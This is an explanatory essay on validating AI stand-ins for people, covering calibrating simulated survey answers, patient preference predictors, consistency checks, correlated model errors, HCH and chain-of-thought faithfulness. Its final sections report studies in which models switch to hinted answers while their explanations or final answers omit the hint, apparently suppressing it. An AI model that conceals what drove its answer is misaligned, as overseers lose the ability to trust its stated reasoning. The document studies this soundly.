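According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), if the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the human answers, giving the predictions full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone. For example, if predictions and answers vary equally and their correlation is 0.2, full weight makes the council's estimate from 100 people and 10,000 simulations only as precise as one from about 62 people. The best weight in that case is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 52.6% instead of 55%.

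The council can estimate the best weight from its own data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples, an estimate using this weight is never less precise than one based on the human sample alone.

### What the simulated answers are worth

The correlation has to be high before simulation saves much, because the formula squares it. This table gives the effective sample size for 100 people.

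| Correlation between predictions and answers | With 10,000 simulated people | With unlimited simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 194 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 505 | 526 |

The twins in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies correlated with real people at about 0.2, so adding ten thousand of them, or even a million, would help about as much as adding four people.

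Real studies have done a little better. Hullman and colleagues report that David Broska and colleagues (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which narrows a confidence interval by about 6%. Stefan Krsteski and colleagues (2025) applied the method to two large social surveys, using 100 human responses, and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. For a simple average, both gains would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human responses.

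Better models would help, but people's answers are only partly predictable. On the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, about 61% of the variation between people was stable. Even a twin that captured all of that stable variation would make a sample of 100 people only about as informative as 254 people without the twin. Jessica Hullman argues in *Validating language models as study participants* that the noise in people's answers is a reason not to expect the large savings researchers report when models label texts, since human labellers usually agree with one another more than survey respondents do.

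The methods may also improve. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* describes versions that give the twins' predictions a different weight for each part of the population. If twins predict drivers well and cyclists badly, this could help by letting the council rely on the twins more for drivers.

Broska and colleagues call a study that combines human and simulated answers a mixed-subjects design, and use the effective sample size to decide how to divide a budget between them. Suppose each human answer costs $5, each simulated one costs one cent, and the council has $1,000, enough to ask 200 people. With a correlation of 0.35, spending $20 on 2,000 simulations leaves enough to ask 196 people and gives an effective sample of about 221. Spending $100 on 10,000 simulations leaves enough for 180 people and gives an effective sample of only 205. With a correlation of 0.2, that second plan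 gives an effective sample of 187, less than the 200 people the council could have asked without simulations.

These figures assume that the council already has the information it needs to build each twin. If every twin first requires a two-hour interview, asking about the tax during that interview would be much cheaper.

### Two other ways to make the correction

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed, subtracts the stand-in's average error from the simulated average. The researcher chooses whom to ask, so she knows each person's probability of selection and can weight the errors accordingly.

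For example, a village has 200 drivers and 800 other residents, each with a twin. The council is especially interested in drivers, so it asks 50 of them and 50 of the others. It finds that the twins overstate support by 20 points among drivers and by 5 points among the rest. The plain average of these errors is 12.5 points, which is too large a correction because drivers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the village. Each driver had a 1 in 4 chance of selection and everyone else had a 1 in 16 chance, so weighting the drivers' errors by 4 and the others' by 16 gives the correct figure of 8 points. In the simplest case, where everyone has the same chance of selection, the method makes the same correction as prediction-powered inference with full weight.

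Learned bias correction uses the human sample to fit a model that predicts the stand-in's error from a person's characteristics. In the village, this model could be as simple as "20 points for drivers, 5 for everyone else". The researcher subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer and averages the results. This is convenient if the error depends on several things at once, such as age, income and distance from a bus stop, but it works only if the fitted pattern is correct. With 100 people and 30 characteristics, the model may fit coincidences in the sample. To guard against this, the researcher can fit the model on one part of the human sample and test its predictions on the other.

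Both methods and prediction-powered inference can also correct regression coefficients and treatment effects, so the council could use them to correct the gap between drivers and non-drivers that the 90% accurate twins had doubled.

### When a model marks another model's answers

Developers often use a language model instead of a human expert to judge another model's answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that an uncorrected judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order.

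Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it agrees with the judge on 95 questions. B shares only 5, so it agrees on 85. The judge scores the weaker model higher because it counts B's additional correct answers as errors.

A sample of human-marked answers can remove this bias. But Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that gives unbiased estimates can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half, however many answers the judge marks. The theorem applies when each answer is marked either right or wrong, and a slightly weaker version holds when the judge can also give marks in between.

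This is because such a judge raises too many false alarms. Suppose the evaluated model and the judge each get 90 of 100 two-choice questions right, and their errors never coincide. The judge then disagrees with the model on 20 questions, but the model is wrong on only 10 of them. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones is 0.44, so 100 human marks plus unlimited judging give as precise an estimate as 180 human marks alone. The judge would help less if it also repeated some of the model's errors.

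In their experiments on a multiple-choice knowledge test and a set of chatbot conversations, savings rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model. It applies when a new system may be better than every available judge, which is when developers most want help.

The limit doesn't directly apply to opinion polls, which have no correct answers and no evaluated model to compare with the judge. In polls, the saving depends only on the correlation and the sample sizes.

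### What the correction needs

Calibration doesn't require an accurate stand-in, but it does require a human sample that represents the people being simulated. If only non-drivers in the village reply to the survey, the council will measure an average error of 5 points when the true average is 8. Simulating more residents won't reveal the discrepancy. If some drivers reply, but too few, the council can give their answers more weight. Hullman and colleagues also describe a method by Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) that combines a model of who replies with a model of how people answer and gives valid results if either model is right.

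The stand-in must also not have learned from the answers used to correct it. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the council's twins on the same 100 residents. The twins now reproduce those people's answers perfectly, so P falls to 0.52, but they may be no better for anyone else, and Q stays at 0.63. With full weight, the estimate becomes 0.52 − (0.52 − 0.63) = 0.63, and the correction has disappeared. Choosing whichever prompt best fits those 100 people can have a milder version of the same effect. The council can avoid this by tuning the twins on some people and correcting them with others. It doesn't have to rule out all leakage, because the model may have seen the question, or old polls about it, as long as it hasn't learned from this sample.

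Both sets of predictions must also come from the same model version and prompt, or the measured errors won't apply to the predictions the council is correcting.

Finally, the human sample has to be large enough to measure the errors. In the fuel tax example, the twins overstated support by 8 points among the 100 people who answered. If the twins give yes-or-no answers that correlate with the real ones at 0.2, the margin of error on that figure is about 12 points, so the council can't be confident that the twins overstate support. It would have to ask about 1,700 people to measure the twins' bias to within 3 points, but only about 1,100 to measure support itself that precisely without using the twins.

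Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as happy to use that data alone. For many small surveys, they probably would. Calibration seems more worthwhile when human answers are very expensive, the simulations are already available, and a 10% gain in effective sample size would matter, as it might in a large health trial. The mathematical guarantees apply over many samples, or as samples grow, so they don't ensure that the estimate from a single sample of 100 is close to the truth.

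Even when all these conditions hold, calibration moves the estimate towards what people say in the survey, which may differ from what they do. If residents tell the council they would cycle to work but actually drive, the corrected twins' traffic predictions will be wrong.

### A corrected average leaves the individual answers alone

Of the 10,000 simulated residents, 6,300 support the tax. The full correction lowers this to 5,500, so the simulation has a net 800 too many supporters. This could happen if 800 opponents have twins that support the tax and every other twin is right. It could also happen if 2,800 opponents have twins that support the tax and 2,000 supporters have twins that oppose it. The corrected average is the same in both cases, but the second simulation gets six times as many people wrong.

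The council could use its human sample to estimate how many twins are wrong. If 30 of the 100 disagree with their person, about 30% of the rest probably do too. That would give the council a reason to doubt every twin, but it wouldn't show which ones are wrong.

Learned bias correction makes this easier to overlook because it changes each simulated answer separately. If a driver's twin answers yes, which the council records as 1, and the predicted error for drivers is 0.20, the corrected answer is 0.80. This number is useful in an average over many drivers, but no driver would cast a vote of 0.80.

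### Using simulations to choose which studies to run

Researchers can avoid most of these conditions by keeping simulated answers out of their final estimates. One such approach, which Hullman and colleagues call simulate-then-validate, is to simulate many possible studies and run only the most promising ones with people.

Suppose the council has 100 draft messages about the fuel tax, of which 10 would change people's minds. A simulation picks 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the other 90. Testing these 35 messages on residents can find 8 that work, while testing 35 at random would find 3 or 4 on average. But if the simulation predicts effects where there are none as often as the worst models in Cui and colleagues' replications, it will also pick about 75 of the 90 useless messages, and the council will still have to test about 83 of the 100.

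Screening is hardest when the real effects are small, as they often are in social science, because a slight bias in the simulation can create or hide an effect. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Manning and colleagues (2024) that simulated situations such as haggling over a mug. The simulations got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones.

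The choice of model can also affect which ideas a laboratory keeps. In the headline experiment that Hoq and Weninger repeated with three models, people rated headlines that favoured their own political side as more accurate than those that favoured the other. GPT-5.2 reproduced 86% of this gap, Google's Gemma 2 reproduced 36%, and the small Llama model reproduced none of it. A laboratory that screened its ideas with Llama would have dropped a real effect before testing it on people.

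Calibration would have exposed that error because it compares simulated answers with human ones. Screening exposes errors only among the ideas that pass, because nobody tests the rest. The council could estimate how many good messages it is losing by adding a few randomly chosen rejects to each human study. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report both the human results and how they used simulations to select their studies, so that others can learn how far to trust a simulated ranking in that field.

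## What can be checked when the person cannot be asked?

A council that doubts its simulated residents can ask some real ones, but doctors can't ask a patient who is unable to communicate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

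In medical ethics, whoever decides for such a patient is usually expected to choose as she would have chosen herself, a standard called substituted judgment. The aim is fidelity to her choice, since doctors often have no medically correct answer to offer. To help, Earp and colleagues propose a digital twin called a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on S's emails, posts and medical records, and on any questionnaires she filled in while well. It would predict whether she would want the feeding, how sure she would be, and how she would want other people to decide for her.

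Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a simpler predictor, which would use public surveys of treatment choices to predict a patient's choice from facts such as age and gender. The surveys might show that most young women like S would refuse the feeding, while her own emails suggest that she would accept it.

Neither kind of predictor is in use. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital had adopted one 18 years after the original proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that their own prototype is unfinished. They also concede that nobody could confirm its prediction about S. She may have left no record of her views, and she can't answer now. If she dies, nobody can ask her later, and if she recovers, she may no longer want what she wanted before. The same problems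 apply equally to her husband's prediction, so they recommend comparing the available methods with one another.

### How well families predict

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the relatives or friends who would decide for them. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

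*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, with a range from 33% to 100%. It also lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

Surrogates could be right 68% of the time without knowing what a particular patient wants if most people would give the same answer. A follow-up by the same three researchers, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), tested a rule that used only the patient's medical outlook. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier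 to predict than those in the full review.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* provides an extreme example. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96% of surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time.

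Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Several critics replied that it would need to be much more accurate to justify its cost and its intrusion into private correspondence. Whatever the right margin, a predictor should be more accurate than both surrogates and always guessing the most common answer.

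### Testing on people who can answer

Researchers can test a predictor on people who are able to say what they would want. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing and retirement. They trained and tested three statistical models, none of them a language model, to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners did, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6% on people left out of the training. This accuracy is promising if opinion was evenly divided, but less so if about 70% of the participants gave the same answer, because always predicting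 that answer would be about as accurate.

The participants in such a test always differ in some way from the patients of interest. People who answer a survey on ageing are mostly much older than S, and none of them is in her condition. Researchers can give more weight to younger participants, but they can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. A healthy person who imagines life in a hospital bed may also answer differently from someone who is already in one.

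Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide. Researchers would give a predictor only data from before the loss, then compare its prediction with what the patient said shortly before losing that ability. Participants would have less to imagine. But this approach favours patients whose decline doctors can foresee, such as people with dementia. Unlike S, who had no warning, these patients have had time to think about their care and discuss it.

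Evidence from other subjects is a weaker substitute. Earp and colleagues cite the 85% normalised accuracy from the interview study by Park's team as a reason to expect good medical predictions. But those interviews didn't help with the economic games. Researchers would also have to test separately whether someone's emails predict her medical choices.

Hospitals hold large numbers of recorded decisions that a predictor could be tested against, but these may not match what patients wanted. In a post on a BMJ blog, developers of a planned resuscitation predictor asked whether they should train it to predict the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after talking it over. These can differ systematically. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic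 patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. Suppose a man would refuse resuscitation but his file contains no order, because he doesn't trust doctors and has never told one. If a predictor wrongly predicts that he would want resuscitation, a test against his file would score that prediction as correct.

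### Asking patients who recover

Some patients regain the ability to answer, and doctors can then ask them whether a prediction was right. A press article, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, reports that a researcher named Ahmad plans to test his models this way with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He acknowledges that he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. He hopes the models will eventually predict preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as families do.

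Suppose a hospital follows a predictor's advice for 100 patients. It predicts that 60 would want treatment and 40 would not, and the 40 die without it. Of the 60 who get treatment, 20 recover enough to answer, and 18 of them say they had wanted it. The hospital might report an accuracy of 90%, but it has checked only predictions in favour of treatment. If 15 of the 40 who died had wanted to live, nobody would find out. The hospital also can't ask the 40 treated patients who didn't recover enough to answer, and they may include those most opposed to being kept alive in that state.

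The hospital could keep the predictions secret from doctors and families during the test, so that the predictions don't affect who survives. But doctors and families would still end treatment for some patients on other grounds, so the survivors would not be typical of all the patients.

Recovered patients may also have changed their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but roughly 30% changed unpredictably. If 30% of recovered patients had changed their minds about the treatment in question, a perfect predictor of their earlier wishes would appear to be right only 70% of the time. A patient who has recovered well also knows the outcome, which she couldn't have known when she needed the decision.

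### Answers that have to fit together

We can detect some errors without asking anyone. If a predictor indicates that S would accept a ventilator for a 10% chance of recovery but refuse it for a 30% chance of the same recovery, at least one answer is wrong. Her family can't tell which, but they have good reason to distrust the predictor.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for AI systems whose answers people can't verify directly. They ask questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows those answers, and check whether the system's answers are related in that way. For example, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving. If the forecaster gives it only a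 40% chance of surviving, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

Chess was the clearest case that Fluri and colleagues tested. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, so people can't tell whether its evaluation of a position is right. But if a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the correct evaluation. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations across orientations, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Even a novice can see that at least one of Leela's evaluations was badly wrong in each of those 180.

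Such errors become harder to find as a system improves. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

The language models in the study were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability of its opposite. The two should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of the pairs. In a check based on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the answers showed large violations for 58.8% of the questions. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail when given the real criminal record but granted it when given a worse one.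 These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

A predictor can pass the consistency checks and still be wrong. The rule that predicts treatment for anyone with at least a 1% chance of a good recovery is perfectly consistent, yet it was wrong about more than one patient in five. It would make the same prediction for S as for anyone else with her outlook.

Developers can also remove contradictions without learning anything about the subject. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, the rate of large contradictions between its two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the model became slightly worse at giving the same answer to reworded questions, and it didn't get better at following Bayes' rule.

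*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a successor to that study, describes a program that adjusts a forecaster's answers to make them consistent. If a predictor gives a 60% chance that S would want the feeding and a 50% chance that she wouldn't, such a program might change these to 55% and 45%. The new pair is consistent but adds no information about S. Answers may still be inconsistent after one adjustment, because the program adjusts "would want it" by asking about "would not want it", and adjusts that answer by asking about the negation of "would not want it", which the model may not treat as the original question.

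Contradictions are harder to interpret in a stand-in than in chess, because a contradiction proves an error only if the right answers can't contradict each other, and people's answers can. Suppose that S, when she was well, would have accepted an operation described as having "a 90% chance of survival" but refused one described as having "a 10% chance of death". A predictor that gives both answers contradicts itself but represents her faithfully. Her family would have to decide whether they want to know what she would have said or what she would have settled on after noticing the conflict. A consistency check is suited to the second question, but it assumes that she would have settled on something.

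### When several stand-ins agree

S's family might consult three predictors instead of one. How strongly agreement among the three supports their prediction depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

If three simulated reasoners are each right on about 80% of yes/no questions and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 52% of questions, and their unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5% of the time (0.8/52).

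Now suppose that all three predictors give the same answer on half the questions, that this answer is right 80% of the time, and that they still err independently on the rest. Each predictor is still right on 80% of questions overall, so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 questions.

| Predictors | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
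|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 512 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Three, sharing an answer on half the questions | 656 | 104 | 13.7% |
| Ten, sharing an answer on half the questions | 454 | 100 | 18.1% |

When the three predictors can draw on a shared answer, they agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence. Unanimity among ten is slightly weaker still, because ten predictors seldom agree unless they are drawing on a shared answer, which gives the family only one independent prediction.

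Researchers can detect the sharing by testing the predictors on the same people, as long as those people can answer. Two predictors would both be wrong on about 40 of 1,000 questions if they were independent, and on about 120 in the shared case.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes of this kind in multiple-choice tests. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, since two good models will agree on many questions simply by being right. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. They found substantial correlation between models' errors, and more of it between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. The correlation was also substantially higher between models that were individually accurate. Agreement between the predictors a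 family would most want to consult may therefore add the least evidence.

Part of this may be due to the questions because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, and better models may choose them more often for that reason. The family would be misled either way. Unlike Kim and colleagues' measure, the one in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on using one model to supervise another, also counts agreement on right answers, with a correction for accuracy, and can use the probabilities that models give to each option.

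These measurements come from questions with correct answers. Shared errors about a particular person could be more common, because her predictors would also share their evidence. If a gloomy email S wrote about a relative's illness didn't reflect her settled view, three predictors trained on her emails could all get that view wrong, even if their developers had nothing else in common.

S's husband knows things about her that she never wrote down, so a predictor's agreement with him would seem more informative, unless the predictor learned from him. One version of the P4 that Earp and colleagues consider would learn from what relatives say about the patient's preferences. If the husband has told that predictor that S would want the feeding, its agreement with him adds very little.

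### People who reflect for longer than anyone can

S could once have answered for herself, but an idealised reasoner stands in for someone who never existed. The family might want to know what S would have decided after months of reflection, with every relevant fact and the best arguments on both sides. She couldn't tell them even if she woke up tomorrow, because she never went through that reflection.

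Researchers could check small parts of this process against how real people reason. They could give volunteers a week to think about a treatment and discuss it with doctors, then see whether simulated volunteers changed their minds in the same way. A match would be evidence that the simulation is accurate for a week's reflection on that kind of question. But people may reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first. If so, there would be no single answer that S "would have reached" for a longer simulation to match.

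Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, suggested a more precise way to define an idealised answer. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person with access to a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if she had access to the machine. Both the process and its name, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), are recursive.

HCH's answer to a question is whatever a person, Hugh, would answer if he could put further questions to HCH. To decide whether a city should adopt a fuel tax, Hugh might ask how much people would cut their driving and what would happen to poorer households. A separate copy of Hugh works on each question and can ask further questions of its own. The original Hugh reads the answers and writes his conclusion.

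Without a limit, this definition can fail to determine an answer. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine and repeating the reply, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the definition. One remedy is to number the levels. HCH₀ is Hugh working alone, HCH₁ is Hugh with access to HCH₀, HCH₂ is Hugh with access to HCH₁, and so on. If each Hugh has an hour and asks five questions, HCH₄ consists of 781 Hughs (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625), who together do 781 hours of work, though none thinks for more than an hour.

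A developer who builds a stand-in for Hugh can check a single step against the real Hugh. She gives him a question and a set of answers to his further questions, lets him work for an hour, and compares his conclusion with the stand-in's. With enough patience she could run HCH₁ with real people, though the same Hugh couldn't answer all six questions without remembering the earlier ones.

Small errors add up, as they do in long simulated conversations. If a stand-in matches Hugh on 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it has only about a 0.04% chance of matching him on all 781. Many of those errors would probably do no harm, but one near the top, or one that many Hughs rely on, could change the conclusion. The deeper questions might also be unlike any the real Hugh has answered in a test.

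### Splitting a question among real people

The research organisation Ought (2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews to test part of a separate issue, whether splitting up a question produces good answers even when people do every step. Someone who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, then supported it with smaller claims and backed those with short quotations. Another reader added quotations that counted against these claims.

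Each judge looked at one step of an argument, such as whether some quotations supported a smaller claim, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The judges never saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step seemed valid.

People who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps on average, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. With a single step, in which the judge saw quotations for and against the main claim, it was right 65% of the time. The difference is too small to show that the extra steps helped. Both figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the results. Under two other rules, accuracy on the full arguments was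 59% and 55%.

Splitting claims into smaller ones caused some mistakes. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this. In other cases, each smaller claim was believable, but the judges didn't notice that together they failed to establish the main one.

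This was a small test of something much simpler than HCH. The judges evaluated arguments that a well-informed person had written, while the Hughs would have to work out which questions to ask. The judges were also different people who often disagreed sharply about the same step, and copies of Hugh might disagree less. Ought expected longer arguments and better instructions to help. The experiment shows that a group can sometimes tell a sound argument from an unsound one when no member sees the whole argument, but it gives little reason to think that hundreds of Hughs would reason as well as one Hugh with hundreds of hours.

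A larger tree also has more chances to produce an argument that is persuasive but false. If the Hugh above finds it convincing, he passes it on, so the arguments that reach the top will be those that best convince Hugh, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if the copies of Hugh all want the same thing and so, unlike company employees with rival interests, have no reason to distort arguments deliberately. An honest Hugh can still be persuaded by a bad argument and pass it on.

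### Good judgement by definition

Nobody has run HCH at great depth with exact copies of a person, so there is no record of what it would answer. A developer can compare her approximation only with other approximations. Even if they agree, they may share an error, as the three predictors did.

One defence is that HCH doesn't need a record of good answers because it defines what a good answer is. Christiano called it the best precisely specified model he had for "a human's enlightened judgment", though he also considered it problematic. On this defence, HCH's judgement is enlightened by definition, much as the metal bar that once defined the metre was a metre long by definition. A precise definition is useful because people who argue about what S would want "on reflection" may have different kinds of reflection in mind, and HCH specifies exactly which process is meant.

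The comparison with the metre fails when HCH gives an answer that people have reason to reject. Suppose HCH₄ concludes that doctors should stop feeding S, and someone traces this to one Hugh who misread a medical report. Nearly everyone would call the conclusion a mistake, but they could do so only if they had some idea of good judgement that was independent of HCH₄'s output.

The definition also depends on choices that seem arbitrary. If HCH₄ favours the fuel tax when each Hugh has one hour and opposes it when each has two, the definition gives two answers, and the word "enlightened" doesn't determine which to use. The longer limit isn't necessarily better, because Hugh may tire and reason worse in his second hour. Developers can check for such instability by varying the time, the number of questions and the depth. They can also test whether deeper trees do better on questions with known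 answers, such as arithmetic problems or claims about a film review. Success would be evidence that splitting up questions helps people reach correct answers of that kind. It wouldn't show S's family whether the process reflects what she cared about, because Hugh is a different person. A version of HCH built from S would first need a faithful stand-in for her.

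## What do stated reasons and partial inspection add?

S's family might find a prediction easier to trust if it came with a reason. Suppose the predictor's output is that S would refuse the feeding, and the reason given is that she once wrote in an email that her grandmother's last months in a hospital bed were no life. The family can look for the email, and if it doesn't exist, they have caught an error. But even if they find it, they won't know whether it influenced the prediction. The model might predict refusal for any 26-year-old woman and cite the email only because it fits.

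Researchers also want to know why people act as they do, because people's reasons affect how they respond when circumstances change. *What People Almost Did* (2026) opens with the question of whether teenagers would share more online if fewer adults could see their posts. A simulation could correctly reproduce how rarely teenagers post, but its teenagers might hold back out of boredom while real ones hold back because adults are watching. Hiding posts from adults would then change only what the real teenagers do.

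Opacity is a matter of degree. A model that nobody fully understands can still produce an explanation of its answer, and researchers who have its weights can measure what happens inside it. The explanation and the measurements both give partial evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from fidelity to a person, since a model could faithfully describe a process unlike that person's.

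The usual test of faithfulness changes something in the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

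Models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in 69.7% of the switches, excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for those telling the model it had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation.

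These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also used a second method, which first searched for words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinions, compared with 53.9% for those opinions under the first method. The two methods differ in how they count chains of thought that mention the professor but then appear to reach the answer by other means. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models that Park and colleagues used to simulate survey participants, ranked seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second.

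Young adapted a test from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and thinks the difference probably comes from more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

People who read only the final answer learn less than those who also read the chain of thought. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

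A researcher could test the twin of the woman from the interview in the same way. If adding the woman's party to the transcript changes the twin's vote on the fuel tax from "for" to "against", but the twin's explanation discusses only the long commute, the explanation has left out something that mattered. Passing this test would give some assurance about the effect of party, but little about influences that the researcher didn't think to vary.

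### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. An explanation that compresses an enormous calculation into a few sentences has to leave things out, and an omission doesn't prove that the rest is false.

They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed it in every condition. They then applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the text had been contributing to it. This happened in over 20% of cases in many conditions, and in 60% of cases in one condition. In another test, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer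 changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for the same question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, but it stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint came from hidden labels or marks beside the options, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Even a 90% chance over 16 attempts can still mean that a single explanation will usually omit the hint. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of the 16 will do so about 90% of the time.

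A hint can also affect an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. Suppose adding the woman's party leads her twin to write three sentences about the cost of commuting and then answer "against". The researcher deletes the party, keeps the three sentences, and asks for the answer again. If it is still "against", the party influenced the answer through those sentences. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints partly work this way.

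This is good evidence that a chain of thought can contribute to the answer. But the researcher still couldn't tell from the three sentences whether the twin was stereotyping the woman by her party. For her purpose, an explanation that omits the main influence is about as unhelpful as a false one.

### Why a plausible reason is weak evidence of fidelity

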